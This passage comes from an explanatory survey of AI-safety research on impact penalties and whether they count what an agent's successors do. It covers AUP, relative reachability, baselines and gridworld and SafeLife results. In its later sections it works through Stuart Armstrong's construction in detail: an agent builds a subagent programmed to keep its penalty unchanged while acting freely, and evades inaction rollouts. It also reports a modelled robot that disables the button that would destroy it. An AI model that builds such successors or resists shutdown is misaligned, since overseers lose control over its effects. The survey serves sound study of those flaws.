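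The robot first works out the lowest and highest averages that each action still allows. Walking gives a range from 3 to 6, public transport from 2 to 4, and staying home only 0. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the range for public transport. If the robot takes public transport and reaches the market, it sets a new target a quarter of the way up the range available there. This is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. If it arrives too late, its new target is 0. The average is still correct:

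$$\tfrac23 \times 3.75 + \tfrac13 \times 0 = 2.5.$$

To average 3.75 at the market, the robot buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. It could also meet the original target in other ways. For example, it could walk to the market and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay home.

Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. They prove that the expected totals will fall within the aspiration if that aspiration was attainable at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof covers environments with finitely many states, none of which can recur. Tercan and Prabhu found that earlier learning methods for lexicographic goals were heuristics without such guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

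The guarantee can also cover probabilities, so an agent could pursue its main target while keeping the chance of an undesired event to at most, for example, 0.01. In principle, that event could be a maximizer running at the end, though the designers would first have to define "maximizer" in terms of the states in the agent's model. The guarantee does not cover quantities that the designers left out.

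#### Spending the freedom on safety

At each step, Dima and colleagues' agent can pick one candidate from all its available actions, using any criteria its designers choose. It then mixes in other actions as needed to bring the expected totals back into range. This differs from a strict tie-break because the agent uses safety criteria to help pick the candidate before it corrects the expected totals.

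Several of the team's criteria resemble low impact. The closest is the expected distance between the states in which a task begins and ends. A maximizer that had rebuilt the world by the end of the task would score very badly. However, a task in this framework ends when the agent becomes inactive or gets another task, so a maximizer switched on in the last minute would add little to that distance.

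Dima and colleagues also suggest comparing the agent's behavior with a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people do similar jobs. This measures how unusual the behavior is, not how much it affects the world. It might still count against plan B, even if it ignored everything the maximizer did later, because people who make nine paperclips don't normally build a maximizer afterward. But if people routinely started automated helpers, starting one would look normal.

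Their other main criterion, "disordering potential", is a measure of ability. It is how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried or if something inside it failed, and it is partly meant to discourage the agent from gaining power.

The team's simplest criteria did not work as hoped. In a toy problem, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. One criterion told it to keep its targets away from the extremes of what was possible. The agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then did nothing for the rest of the week. Another criterion told it to avoid extreme actions. The agent did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth, and then had to harvest six on each of the last two. The team attributed this to both criteria looking only one step ahead. A secondary criterion that ignores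 later steps could fail to stop an agent from building a maximizing successor for the same reason.

#### How much randomness is safe?

To avoid strict minimization, the agent chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j(a)\Big),$$

where the $g_j$ are the safety criteria, the $\alpha_j$ are their weights, and a larger $\beta$ makes the agent stricter. The series also suggests setting $\beta$ so that the odds between the safest and the least safe action have a fixed value.

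This protects against errors in the criteria, but it could be dangerous if the agent can build a maximizer. Suppose plans A, B and C are single actions, and the agent is 100 times as likely to choose A as B, and 100 times as likely to choose A as C. It then chooses B or C, and so starts a maximizer, with probability 2/102, or about 2%. Over a hundred such tasks, the chance that it starts at least one maximizer is about 86%. An agent that strictly minimized impact would choose A every time if the impact scores were right.

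Another suggestion from the series avoids most of this problem. The agent can filter out bad actions by one criterion, then choose randomly among the rest. If it kept only plans in the lowest tenth of the range of impacts, the cut-off in this example would be 100.9, and only plan A would remain. If many harmless plans were available, the agent could still choose among them at random.

#### Other agents

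The successor problem appears in a footnote in the series. An agent that does not maximize anything might "outsource" the maximization, so a proper rule would have to forbid it from causing others to maximize. The team considered this beyond the project's scope at the time. Dima and colleagues do not address it in their paper either.

*[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* proposes organizing complex tasks by splitting them into levels of subtasks, and Dima and colleagues note that each subtask can become an aspiration for the level below. A helper that receives such an aspiration has a limited goal. This is reassuring for delegation, but nothing requires the agent to follow the same pattern when it builds something outside the planned hierarchy.

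### From targets to human power

Heitzig's later work moves away from targets. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that favors actions that leave people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the measure further. They define the power of a person $h$ as

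$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $C_g$ is how well the person can attain goal $g$, discounted for delay, and $\zeta$ rewards reliability. They favor $\zeta = 2$. Ignoring delay, someone who can choose any one of four goals and be sure of attaining it has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the person has 0 bits. The full objective combines this power across people and over time, giving extra weight to those who have least.

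Heitzig and Potham contrast this with impact measures that assess which options an agent's actions close off from the agent's own perspective. A measure of human power should detect a successor that took control of everyone's resources, provided that the agent's model predicted the result. Plan B would therefore score very badly. The objective could also constrain another task, for example by requiring that human power never fall, though they warn that this might leave no permissible plan.

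But this agent would want people to have more power, rather than wanting to do its job and otherwise leave the world alone, and its own help can give them that power. In one of the paper's simplified models, a person can achieve more while the robot is active. For most settings, the robot allows itself to be paused but disables the button that would destroy it, since destruction would end its help permanently. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might inadvertently gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries only it can understand.

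None of the situations they analyze involves building another agent, but the same reasoning could support building a capable helper that keeps running after the robot is gone. An agent that prefers low impact would count the helper's effects against that plan, while an agent that prefers human power could count them in the plan's favor.

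## Which measures of impact count what a successor does?

In the paperclip example, plan A (make nine paperclips and stop) beats plan B (make nine paperclips and leave a maximizer running) only if plan B's impact score includes what the maximizer does later. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of an impact measure into two choices. The baseline is the world that the agent compares its own world with, and the deviation measure is how the agent calculates the distance between the two. Either choice can leave the maximizer out of the score.

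### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Measuring impact against this baseline counts anything a successor changes, but it also counts every other change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of a sushi restaurant that has a conveyor belt. A dish is moving toward a customer who will eat it at the end of the belt, and nobody can restore an eaten dish. An agent that tries to keep the world as it was therefore has a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

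The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never done anything. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as a common choice in research on side effects. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. A maximizer that the agent built would not exist in the baseline world, so every difference it makes counts as impact for as long as the agent keeps comparing the world with the baseline. However, the agent may undo its own useful work to return to the baseline.

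Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline a world in which the agent was never switched on. The signal that starts the agent passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, and in the baseline world the gas does block it. They point out that people would probably try again. The baseline world would then soon contain the same agent, and perhaps the same maximizer, so it would hardly differ from the actual one. For the comparison to work, the agent has to ignore these later attempts.

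The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has done so far. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to remove the incentive to undo useful work. Once a maximizing successor is running, it is also running in the baseline, so nothing it does later adds to the impact score. The score therefore includes only those effects of the successor that the agent counts at the step that starts it.

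Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with a vase. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls off and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. They therefore add inaction rollouts, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing more, and compares this with doing nothing from the start of that step. Under plan B, a maximizer is running in the first prediction but not in the second. Building the maximizer in small steps would not spread out the penalty, because the parts do nothing until some step turns the machine on, and the difference appears at that step.

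A rollout has to either stop at some point or give later steps less weight. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single moment, nine steps in. Krakovna and colleagues include all later moments but shrink the weight by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, so everything from step $K$ onward has a total weight of $\gamma^K$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effects of a maximizer that waits 500 steps before starting work would have a total weight of about 0.7%.

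The stepwise baseline also depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. By the same reasoning, once a maximizer is running, the agent would not be penalized for destroying anything the maximizer was about to destroy.

### Twenty billion questions

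An outcome-based measure compares what happens in the two worlds, whoever causes it. The main example is the "twenty billion questions" approach of Armstrong and Levinstein. Designers pick a huge number of varied features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same if all their features match. If $V_w$ is the list of feature values in world $w$, $X$ means that the agent was switched on and $\neg X$ that it was not, the penalty is

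$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

The agent works out how likely each list of feature values is with and without itself, and its impact is the largest difference. Nobody has to measure the features exactly, or even define them well. They are meant to be so numerous and varied that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

This number directly includes the effects of successors, because $P(V_w \mid X)$ covers everything that follows from switching the agent on. The formula doesn't distinguish what the agent does from what its successors do. If plan B's maximizer turned Shanghai into paperclips, the closing numbers would change just as they would if the agent had done it.

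The size of the number is another matter, because the formula takes a maximum over complete lists. Suppose there are a hundred yes-or-no features, and each is a coin toss if the agent stays off. Every list then has probability $2^{-100}$. Now suppose that a maximizer would fix fifty of the features at "no" and leave the rest alone. There are $2^{50}$ lists left, each with probability $2^{-50}$, so

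$$R = 2^{-50} - 2^{-100} \approx 10^{-15}.$$

The maximizer has wrecked half of the features, but the penalty is only about $10^{-15}$. An agent that subtracts $\mu R$ from its task score would ignore this unless $\mu$ were enormous. A secondary criterion works better because it depends only on how the plans rank. If plan A moved a single feature from 50% to 51%, its $R$ would be around $10^{-32}$, and the agent would still choose plan A, provided it could estimate such numbers accurately. Armstrong and Levinstein present the maximum as just one option and suggest that softer versions could work. For example, half the sum of the differences over all lists would be almost 1 for this maximizer.

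They also propose outcome-based measures that do not compare lists of features. One measures how much learning that the agent was switched on could change the expected value of any utility function in a large set. Another treats impact as detectability. If no record remains of some inhabitant of nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. The agent imagines an ideal reasoner who receives random pieces of data about the world, perhaps fifty years later. It then estimates what share of the data this reasoner would need before one answer to "was the agent switched on?" made the evidence ten times as likely as the other. As printed, this number is larger when the impact is smaller, so it would have to be reversed to serve as a penalty. If the agent had built a maximizer that rebuilt the planet, the reasoner would need only a few pieces of data to tell that the agent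 had been switched on.

### What an outcome-based measure can miss

A successor's effects count only if they change the chosen features. Designers have to leave out features too closely tied to the switch. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the agent's own electricity consumption but would allow the whole county's if the agent's share were too small to distinguish from normal variation. The consumption of a small successor on the same computer would also be too small to distinguish. A large successor should change some feature, but the measure has to give that change enough weight. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's warning about an agent whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits shift noticeably within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that the choice of features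 has to reflect what people care about.

Effects also have to be predictable to count. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an agent that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly as a result Alice wins instead of Bob. They do not want this to count as a large impact, and it doesn't, because the agent could not have foreseen it and the probabilities barely change. Most of what a maximizer would do is also unpredictable in detail, but the agent doesn't need to know how the maximizer would take control of Shanghai to predict that the stock exchange would probably stop working normally. The main danger is that the agent misjudges what it is building and mistakes a maximizer for a harmless machine.

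The agent also has to read its features at some date, so it can miss effects that come later. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early essay on AUP, calls delaying an effect until after the measured period "impact shunting". A maximizer with a timer would do this. Designers can lengthen the period, but then chaotic effects and drifting planets take up more of the score. The essay proposes penalizing every action that does not bring the agent's goal closer. This would penalize building the maximizer in plan B, where it adds nothing to nine finished paperclips, but not in plan C, where it makes them.

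Designers can also exempt a successor by accident. A low-impact agent may be unable to send even a useful message, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest excluding the content of its message $O$ from the penalty:

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)\big|.$$

In the baseline world, a device that produces random messages happens to produce $O$ as well. If $O$ is the source code of a maximizer and someone runs it, the maximizer is at work in both worlds, so $R$ is close to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein state that this method does not make the message itself safe. They also worry that several low-impact agents could have a large impact together, and propose making each agent indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others. If the others included successors, this would remove successors from the score too.

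### Relative reachability and AUP

Ability-based measures compare what the agent itself could achieve in the two worlds. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise describes the futures that AUP and a related method protect as "the agent's own options".

Relative reachability starts from how easily the agent could get from one state of the world, $x$, to another, $y$. If $N$ is the number of steps this takes under a given policy, then

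$$\text{reach}(x, y) = \max_{\text{policies}} E\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes distant states count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, this is just the agent's best chance of ever getting to $y$. For an actual state $s$ and a baseline state $s'$, Krakovna and colleagues define the impact as

$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(s', y) - \text{reach}(s, y),\ 0\big).$$

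Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states $S$, with gains counted as zero. Earlier methods measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. They gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since either makes the return impossible.

AUP replaces states with goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s, a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued goal $i$ as well as it could, with later rewards discounted. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

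$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

They divide this by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, multiply it by a weight $\lambda$ and subtract it from the task reward. The penalty counts gains as much as losses, and Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that expects people to shut it down. If the agent hides in the factory, it can achieve more than it could when switched off. A penalty on losses alone would allow hiding, but AUP penalizes it.

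These formulas count what a successor does only insofar as it changes the agent's own prospects. Suppose there are ten possible states, and the agent could reach eight of them if it did nothing. Let $\gamma = 1$, and suppose AUP has one auxiliary goal per state, worth 1 if the agent reaches that state.

| What the successor does | Outcome-based measure | Relative reachability | AUP, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
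| Cuts the agent off from two of the eight states | counts the changes it makes | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Opens the other two states to the agent | counts the changes it makes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Repaints a city, but the agent could stop it and paint the city back | counts the new colors | 0 | 0 |

AUP would heavily penalize an agent for building a maximizer that took all the world's steel, because the agent could no longer do anything that needs steel. But the agent could deliberately avoid any penalty by arranging for the maximizer to leave the agent's own options intact while still taking the steel.

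A subtler problem is that $Q_i$ measures what the agent could achieve, which may differ from what it will do. Suppose the agent sets a successor rolling toward a vase but could still step in front of it, and one auxiliary goal is to keep the vase whole. An agent pursuing that goal would step in, so setting the successor rolling hardly changes $Q_i$. But the actual agent is making paperclips, and the vase breaks. Rollouts also help here. If the agent calculates its $Q$ values after several steps of doing nothing, the vase is already broken in the prediction where it set the successor rolling, and the loss counts. After the rollout ends, however, the formula again assumes an agent that would intervene.

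*Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an agent cannot change how well it could do on its own goal without also changing how well it could do on some other goal, so any such change would incur a nonzero AUP penalty if the penalty covered all computable goals. This does not protect against a satisfied agent, because switching on a maximizer does not change how well the agent could do on a goal it has already met, and in that case the theorem implies nothing about the penalty. The essay also asserts that AUP gives an agent no incentive for "scapegoating", its term for lowering a penalty by shifting responsibility to other agents. According to Naiff and Goel, Armstrong later argued that an agent could get around such measures by creating a subagent.

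### The gridworld experiments

The first tests used gridworlds, small boards where a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baselines and deviation measures, running each 20 times and scaling the results so that 0 meant the unsafe behavior and 1 the desired one. In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, they scored close to 1. On a board where the shortest route pushed a box permanently into a corner, the older measure that only checks whether there is a way back scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

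Turner and colleagues built five gridworlds. In four of them the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it received the reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Side effects carried a 2-point penalty that the agent never observed. These side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling the agent's off switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a human. The AUP agent used 30 random auxiliary goals and a $\lambda$ of 0.67, and it planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board.

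| Design | Crate | Human | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
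| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. The differences in the table therefore come mostly from the baseline and the treatment of gains, and are weak evidence for measuring goals rather than states. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test. It compared outcomes only one step ahead, when the agent could still disable the switch later, so it measured little change from disabling the switch now. It could likewise miss the impact of a successor whose effects came later.

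In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never ended a run by reaching the goal square, because ending the run ended its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. If the penalty were a secondary criterion, it would not stop the agent from finishing, since the task would come first.

The agents in these five worlds could move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. They had no way to build anything, so their good behavior is no evidence about successors.

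### SafeLife

The larger test in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) comes somewhat closer. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its eight neighbors. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells, which form patterns that then develop on their own. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and the Game of Life also allows patterns that send out endless streams of new ones.

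*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for creating gray cells in marked squares or for removing red ones. Green patterns had no effect on its reward, and the researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. They therefore evaluated an ability-based penalty with an outcome-based measure. If the agent started a pattern that later ruined green cells elsewhere, the score included any damage done before the run ended.

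Random goals were too hard to learn in such a large world. The researchers instead let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress each observation into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. Training took five million steps in most tasks. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
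|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Create cells, with random sources of new cells | 111% | 39% |

One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. As $\lambda$ rose, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

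They also tried a simple outcome-based penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state. In the three tasks without random sources, it did about as well as AUP on side effects, or better, but earned less reward. With the random sources, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. One would expect this from a starting-state baseline in a world that keeps changing by itself, and it does not count against outcome-based measures with a better baseline.

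If a successor is defined broadly enough to include a thermostat, an oscillating pattern that the agent leaves behind counts as one, but none of these patterns pursues a goal. The Game of Life can in principle contain a computer, though Wainwright and Eckersley consider one vanishingly unlikely to arise from a random start. SafeLife 1.0 also had no tasks with several agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that an agent may have distant effects on the world that do not show up in its auxiliary values, and this limit matters more for successors.

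### Has anyone tested an agent that can build another?

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) again used the crate and the pacing human. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require an agent to observe the state of the world. No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to report an experiment in which an agent under an impact penalty could choose to build another agent.

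Some papers include parts of such an experiment. In *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), agents can copy themselves, and the reward sums the costs of all the copies but counts only the best copy's success. An impact penalty summed the same way would include what each copy did, but the reward in that study has no term for impact. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favors, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors reduced the rate of harm in trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of favors granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. One agent does cause harm through another in this study, but the second agent already exists, and the harm to be penalized is specified in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the agent's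 own $Q$ values with scores from outside overseers, so a successor would count if the overseers recognized it.

The nearest match is theoretical work by Nayebi, which gives the agent an explicit "spawn" action that starts a new process with its own code, and includes a list of all running subagents in the world state. The low-impact term extends AUP to agents that cannot observe everything. Unlike in the original, the auxiliary functions score states of the world directly, for instance by whether the off switch works, and the penalty is the average change in their expected values from one step to the next. This makes the term closer to an outcome-based measure. If a spawned agent later breaks the off switch, the change adds to the penalty at that step, and an agent that plans far enough ahead will count it against spawning. However, the penalty compares the world to one in which nothing changes,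 so it also counts changes made by people, and the agent may have the same reason to interfere as the agent in the sushi restaurant.

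## How can an agent avoid an ability-based penalty by delegating?

In a series of posts in February 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent can escape AUP by building a second agent. He then rewrote the series as one illustrated post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Its main example is a gridworld that he worked through by hand, without training an agent. This gridworld contains the parts for a second robot, whereas the agent in the earlier AUP gridworlds had nothing to build with.

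### Two buttons and three parts

The agent can move one square per turn, horizontally or vertically. It can also handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. Three parts lie to its west, and it can assemble them into a second robot with the same abilities.

The primary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps onto a blue button in the east. Rewards shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ for each turn of delay, so pressing the button after $n$ turns is worth $\gamma^n$. A one-way door stands just west of the button, and robots can only go through it eastward.

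AUP normally bases its penalty on many auxiliary goals, but here it uses only one, which is to get a robot onto a red button. This is also worth 1 the first time it happens. The red button has no other function. For readers who want a reason to keep robots away from it, Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot that stays nearby too long has a small chance of escaping its confinement.

Let $V$ be the value the agent could expect if it dropped its task and pursued the red button as well as it could. Without a second robot, it would simply walk there, so $V = \gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of moves to the button. It starts eight moves away. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $V$ is therefore $0.99^8$, or about 0.923. The impact $D$ is the difference between $V$ in the actual world and $V$ in the baseline world, and the agent tries to maximize

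$$R_0 - \omega D,$$

where $R_0$ is the reward from the blue button and $\omega$ is the weight of the penalty.

The agent does not intend to press the red button, so $V$ describes a choice that it could make but never will. The agent can exploit this by building a robot that would respond to a button press in whatever way keeps $V$ unchanged, but that behaves quite differently as long as the agent does not press the button.

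### Building the robot without a penalty

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for assembling the robot, because it ends each turn of assembly as far from the red button as it would have if it had stood still.

In Armstrong's construction, the agent first assembles the robot without legs. It then programs the robot to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. Finally, it attaches the legs and switches the robot on. If the red button is at most two moves away, the agent could still walk there before the robot moved. $V$ is the same as if the agent had waited, so the agent gets no penalty for switching the robot on either.

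From then on, the agent does nothing. It also does nothing in the baseline, so the actual and baseline worlds are identical and $D$ is zero on every turn, whatever the robot does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another post in the series, points out that this defeats every impact measure with this baseline, including twenty billion questions, because the distance between a state and itself is zero. If the world is partly random, the two states can differ by chance, and the penalty partly measures that randomness.

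Two idle turns are not enough if the red button is far away, because the robot could still help or hinder the agent later in the walk. The general solution is to program the robot to help or hinder the agent just enough to keep $V$ the same if the agent starts to pursue the red button, and to act freely otherwise.

The same method works for AUP with many auxiliary goals. For each goal $i$, the penalty for building the robot compares $Q_i(s, \text{build})$ with $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$, and both numbers assume that the agent will go on to pursue goal $i$ as well as it can. Suppose the robot would take itself apart as soon as the agent did so. The agent would then be back where it would have been without the robot, so

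$$Q_i(s, \text{build}) = Q_i(s, \varnothing)$$

for every goal, and the penalty is zero. In reality the agent never pursues any of these goals, so the robot never takes itself apart. One commenter described a simpler version, in which the agent builds a robot slightly worse than itself at the auxiliary goal and sets it loose.

Another reader objected that the conditional program looked circular, because the robot's behavior depends on whether the agent is taking the best action for the red button, but which action is best depends on the robot's behavior. Armstrong replied that the robot needs no information about which action is best. If it always gets out of the way when the agent starts moving, walking toward the red button is the best way for the agent to press it, and any other behavior shows that the agent is not trying to press it.

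### What the second robot can become

*Appendix*, an earlier post in the series, shows more clearly how powerful the second robot can become. The agent has to travel down a very long corridor to a blue button. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on. The red button can't be reached without teleporting, so $V$ depends on how quickly the agent could get to a glowing square.

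The agent starts two moves from the nearest glowing square. If the penalty is heavy enough, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying exactly two moves from the nearest one. AUP's designers would want roughly this behavior, since the agent does its job without becoming more powerful. But the agent could instead build a second robot next to itself and then stand still. The new robot can walk to a glowing square and teleport to the blue button. According to the post, the agent prefers this plan if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the robot.

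A reader asked how the agent earns a reward when another robot is on the button. Armstrong answered that if the agent has to be there in person, the robot can carry it there, "after suitably crippling it". The second robot can have exactly the same goal as the agent, including the penalty, and still be almost unrestricted, because the penalty refers to the first agent's abilities.

### Do inaction rollouts close the gap?

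Krakovna and colleagues added inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects, and the rollouts extend far enough ahead to include a robot that becomes active after two turns.

Armstrong considers rollouts with any fixed policy, not just inaction. Suppose the designers use inaction to find the baseline state but predict the future as if the agent followed some other policy $\pi_0$, such as walking in circles. The agent can program the robot to protect the agent's ability to press the red button if the agent follows $\pi_0$, and to act without restriction otherwise. The robot then behaves well in every prediction. In the actual world, the agent stands still, so the robot detects that the agent is not following $\pi_0$ and acts without restriction.

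This trick fails if the designers use inaction for both purposes, because the agent then does nothing in both the prediction and the actual world, so the robot cannot tell them apart. An early version of the post apparently had the agent spin on the spot as a signal. Armstrong corrected it after a reader noticed that the spin would incur a penalty, because the robot would act without restraint in the future where the agent spun and then waited, but not in the future where it only waited.

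With inaction rollouts, the penalty for building the robot therefore depends on what the robot will do while the agent does nothing. Armstrong concludes that this amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the robot. The robot is then restricted, but less tightly than the agent.

A commenter on the post about stepwise inaction thought this limited the problem. The agent can avoid the penalty only by building successors that don't achieve any auxiliary goal, so the designers could choose goals that any successor is bound to achieve. One such goal rewards every state except the one just before the agent creates the successor. If nothing in the world changes without the successor, only the future with the successor achieves this goal, so the agent incurs a penalty for building it. But if other things are changing too, the world leaves that state with or without the successor,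 and both futures achieve the goal.

Armstrong also replied that a penalty on a plan won't deter the agent if every other useful plan has a larger one. The commenter agreed that this comparison matters and described a case in which delegating could help the agent. When an agent steers a car along a winding road, inaction rollouts can add a penalty for every turn of the wheel that prevents a crash. If a successor drives instead, the agent does nothing and avoids these penalties. The commenter considered this a general fault in inaction rollouts that needed fixing.

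### Why the robot can take the short corridor

With the inaction baseline, nothing ever happens in the comparison world, so the baseline value of $V$ stays at $\gamma^8$. Armstrong starts with a penalty on gains alone:

$$D = \max(V - \gamma^8,\ 0).$$

This is zero as long as the agent stays at least eight moves from the red button.

The short corridor to the blue button goes right past the red one. If $\omega$ is large, the agent avoids this corridor and takes a longer one, reaching the blue button in 28 turns. A second robot could take the short corridor and arrive in 9 turns. Delegating is therefore faster if the agent can build the robot in fewer than 19 turns without a penalty. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and building takes five turns, delegating earns $0.99^{14} \approx 0.869$, while walking earns $0.99^{28} \approx 0.755$.

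When the robot is in the square next to the red button, it can press the button in one move. The formula uses the agent's abilities, though, and the agent is still eight moves away, so $V$ is still 0.923 and $D$ is zero. If the formula used the robot's abilities, $V$ would be 0.99. A commenter under the teleporter example explained that the agent treats itself as free to pursue a different goal but can treat the robot's responses as already known. Designers could try adding the robot's abilities to the penalty, but they would first have to define what counts as a successor.

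The loophole works only if the agent gives up some control. Suppose the robot is next to the red button and would obey if the agent shouted "go south!" The agent could then have the button pressed in one turn, so $V$ would rise to 0.99 and the agent would be penalized. The robot would have to take the long corridor to avoid the penalty. If the agent has complete control over the robot, the penalty covers the robot's actions as if they were the agent's own.

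The agent therefore has to write the robot's program early and make it hard to change. If the agent could still reprogram a nearly finished robot, it might be able to use the robot to press the red button sooner, which would raise $V$. This is a perverse incentive for safety, because the penalty is lower for a successor that the agent can't redirect.

### What the robot still cannot do

The inaction baseline still restricts the robot somewhat. Suppose the red button is in the short corridor, so that a robot has to step on it to get through. If the agent built a robot programmed to go that way, the agent's best plan for pressing the button would be to wait for the robot to do it. $V$ would rise toward 1 as the robot approached, and the agent's penalty would grow. The robot therefore has to take the long way around. The agent may still benefit from building it, since the agent might incur a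 penalty even if it took the long way itself.

A small change to the auxiliary goal shows how weak this restriction is. Suppose a robot achieves the goal only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The second robot can go straight over the button by spending two turns on it. The agent can't do the same without a penalty, because approaching the button makes it more able to achieve the goal, even if it plans to stay for two turns.

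The agent must not become more able to achieve the auxiliary goal, but the robot only has to avoid achieving it. Armstrong describes this as a move from AUP to twenty billion questions, because the restriction now applies to what happens rather than what could happen. In the teleporter example, the robot must not press the red button, but it is allowed to learn to teleport.

This does not give AUP all the protection that twenty billion questions provides, because designers do not choose AUP's auxiliary goals so that any bid for power would disturb them. A robot might gain a great deal of power without achieving any of these goals.

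### When delegating is cheaper than acting

So far, the agent could press the blue button itself without a penalty, though slowly. Armstrong then removes the one-way door. An agent that had gone through the door could not return to the red button, so being near the blue button did not raise $V$. Without the door, the last part of the long corridor is also less than eight moves from the red button, and the agent is penalized for every turn it spends there. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the penalty for a turn spent five moves from the red button is $0.99^5 - 0.99^8$, or about 0.028, before multiplying by $\omega$.

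The agent now incurs some penalty on every route to the blue button. If it builds a robot and stays where it is, it is still eight moves from the red button and incurs no penalty. Delegating therefore has a lower penalty than any plan in which the agent presses the button itself. Even if building the robot incurred a small penalty, delegating could be the better plan.

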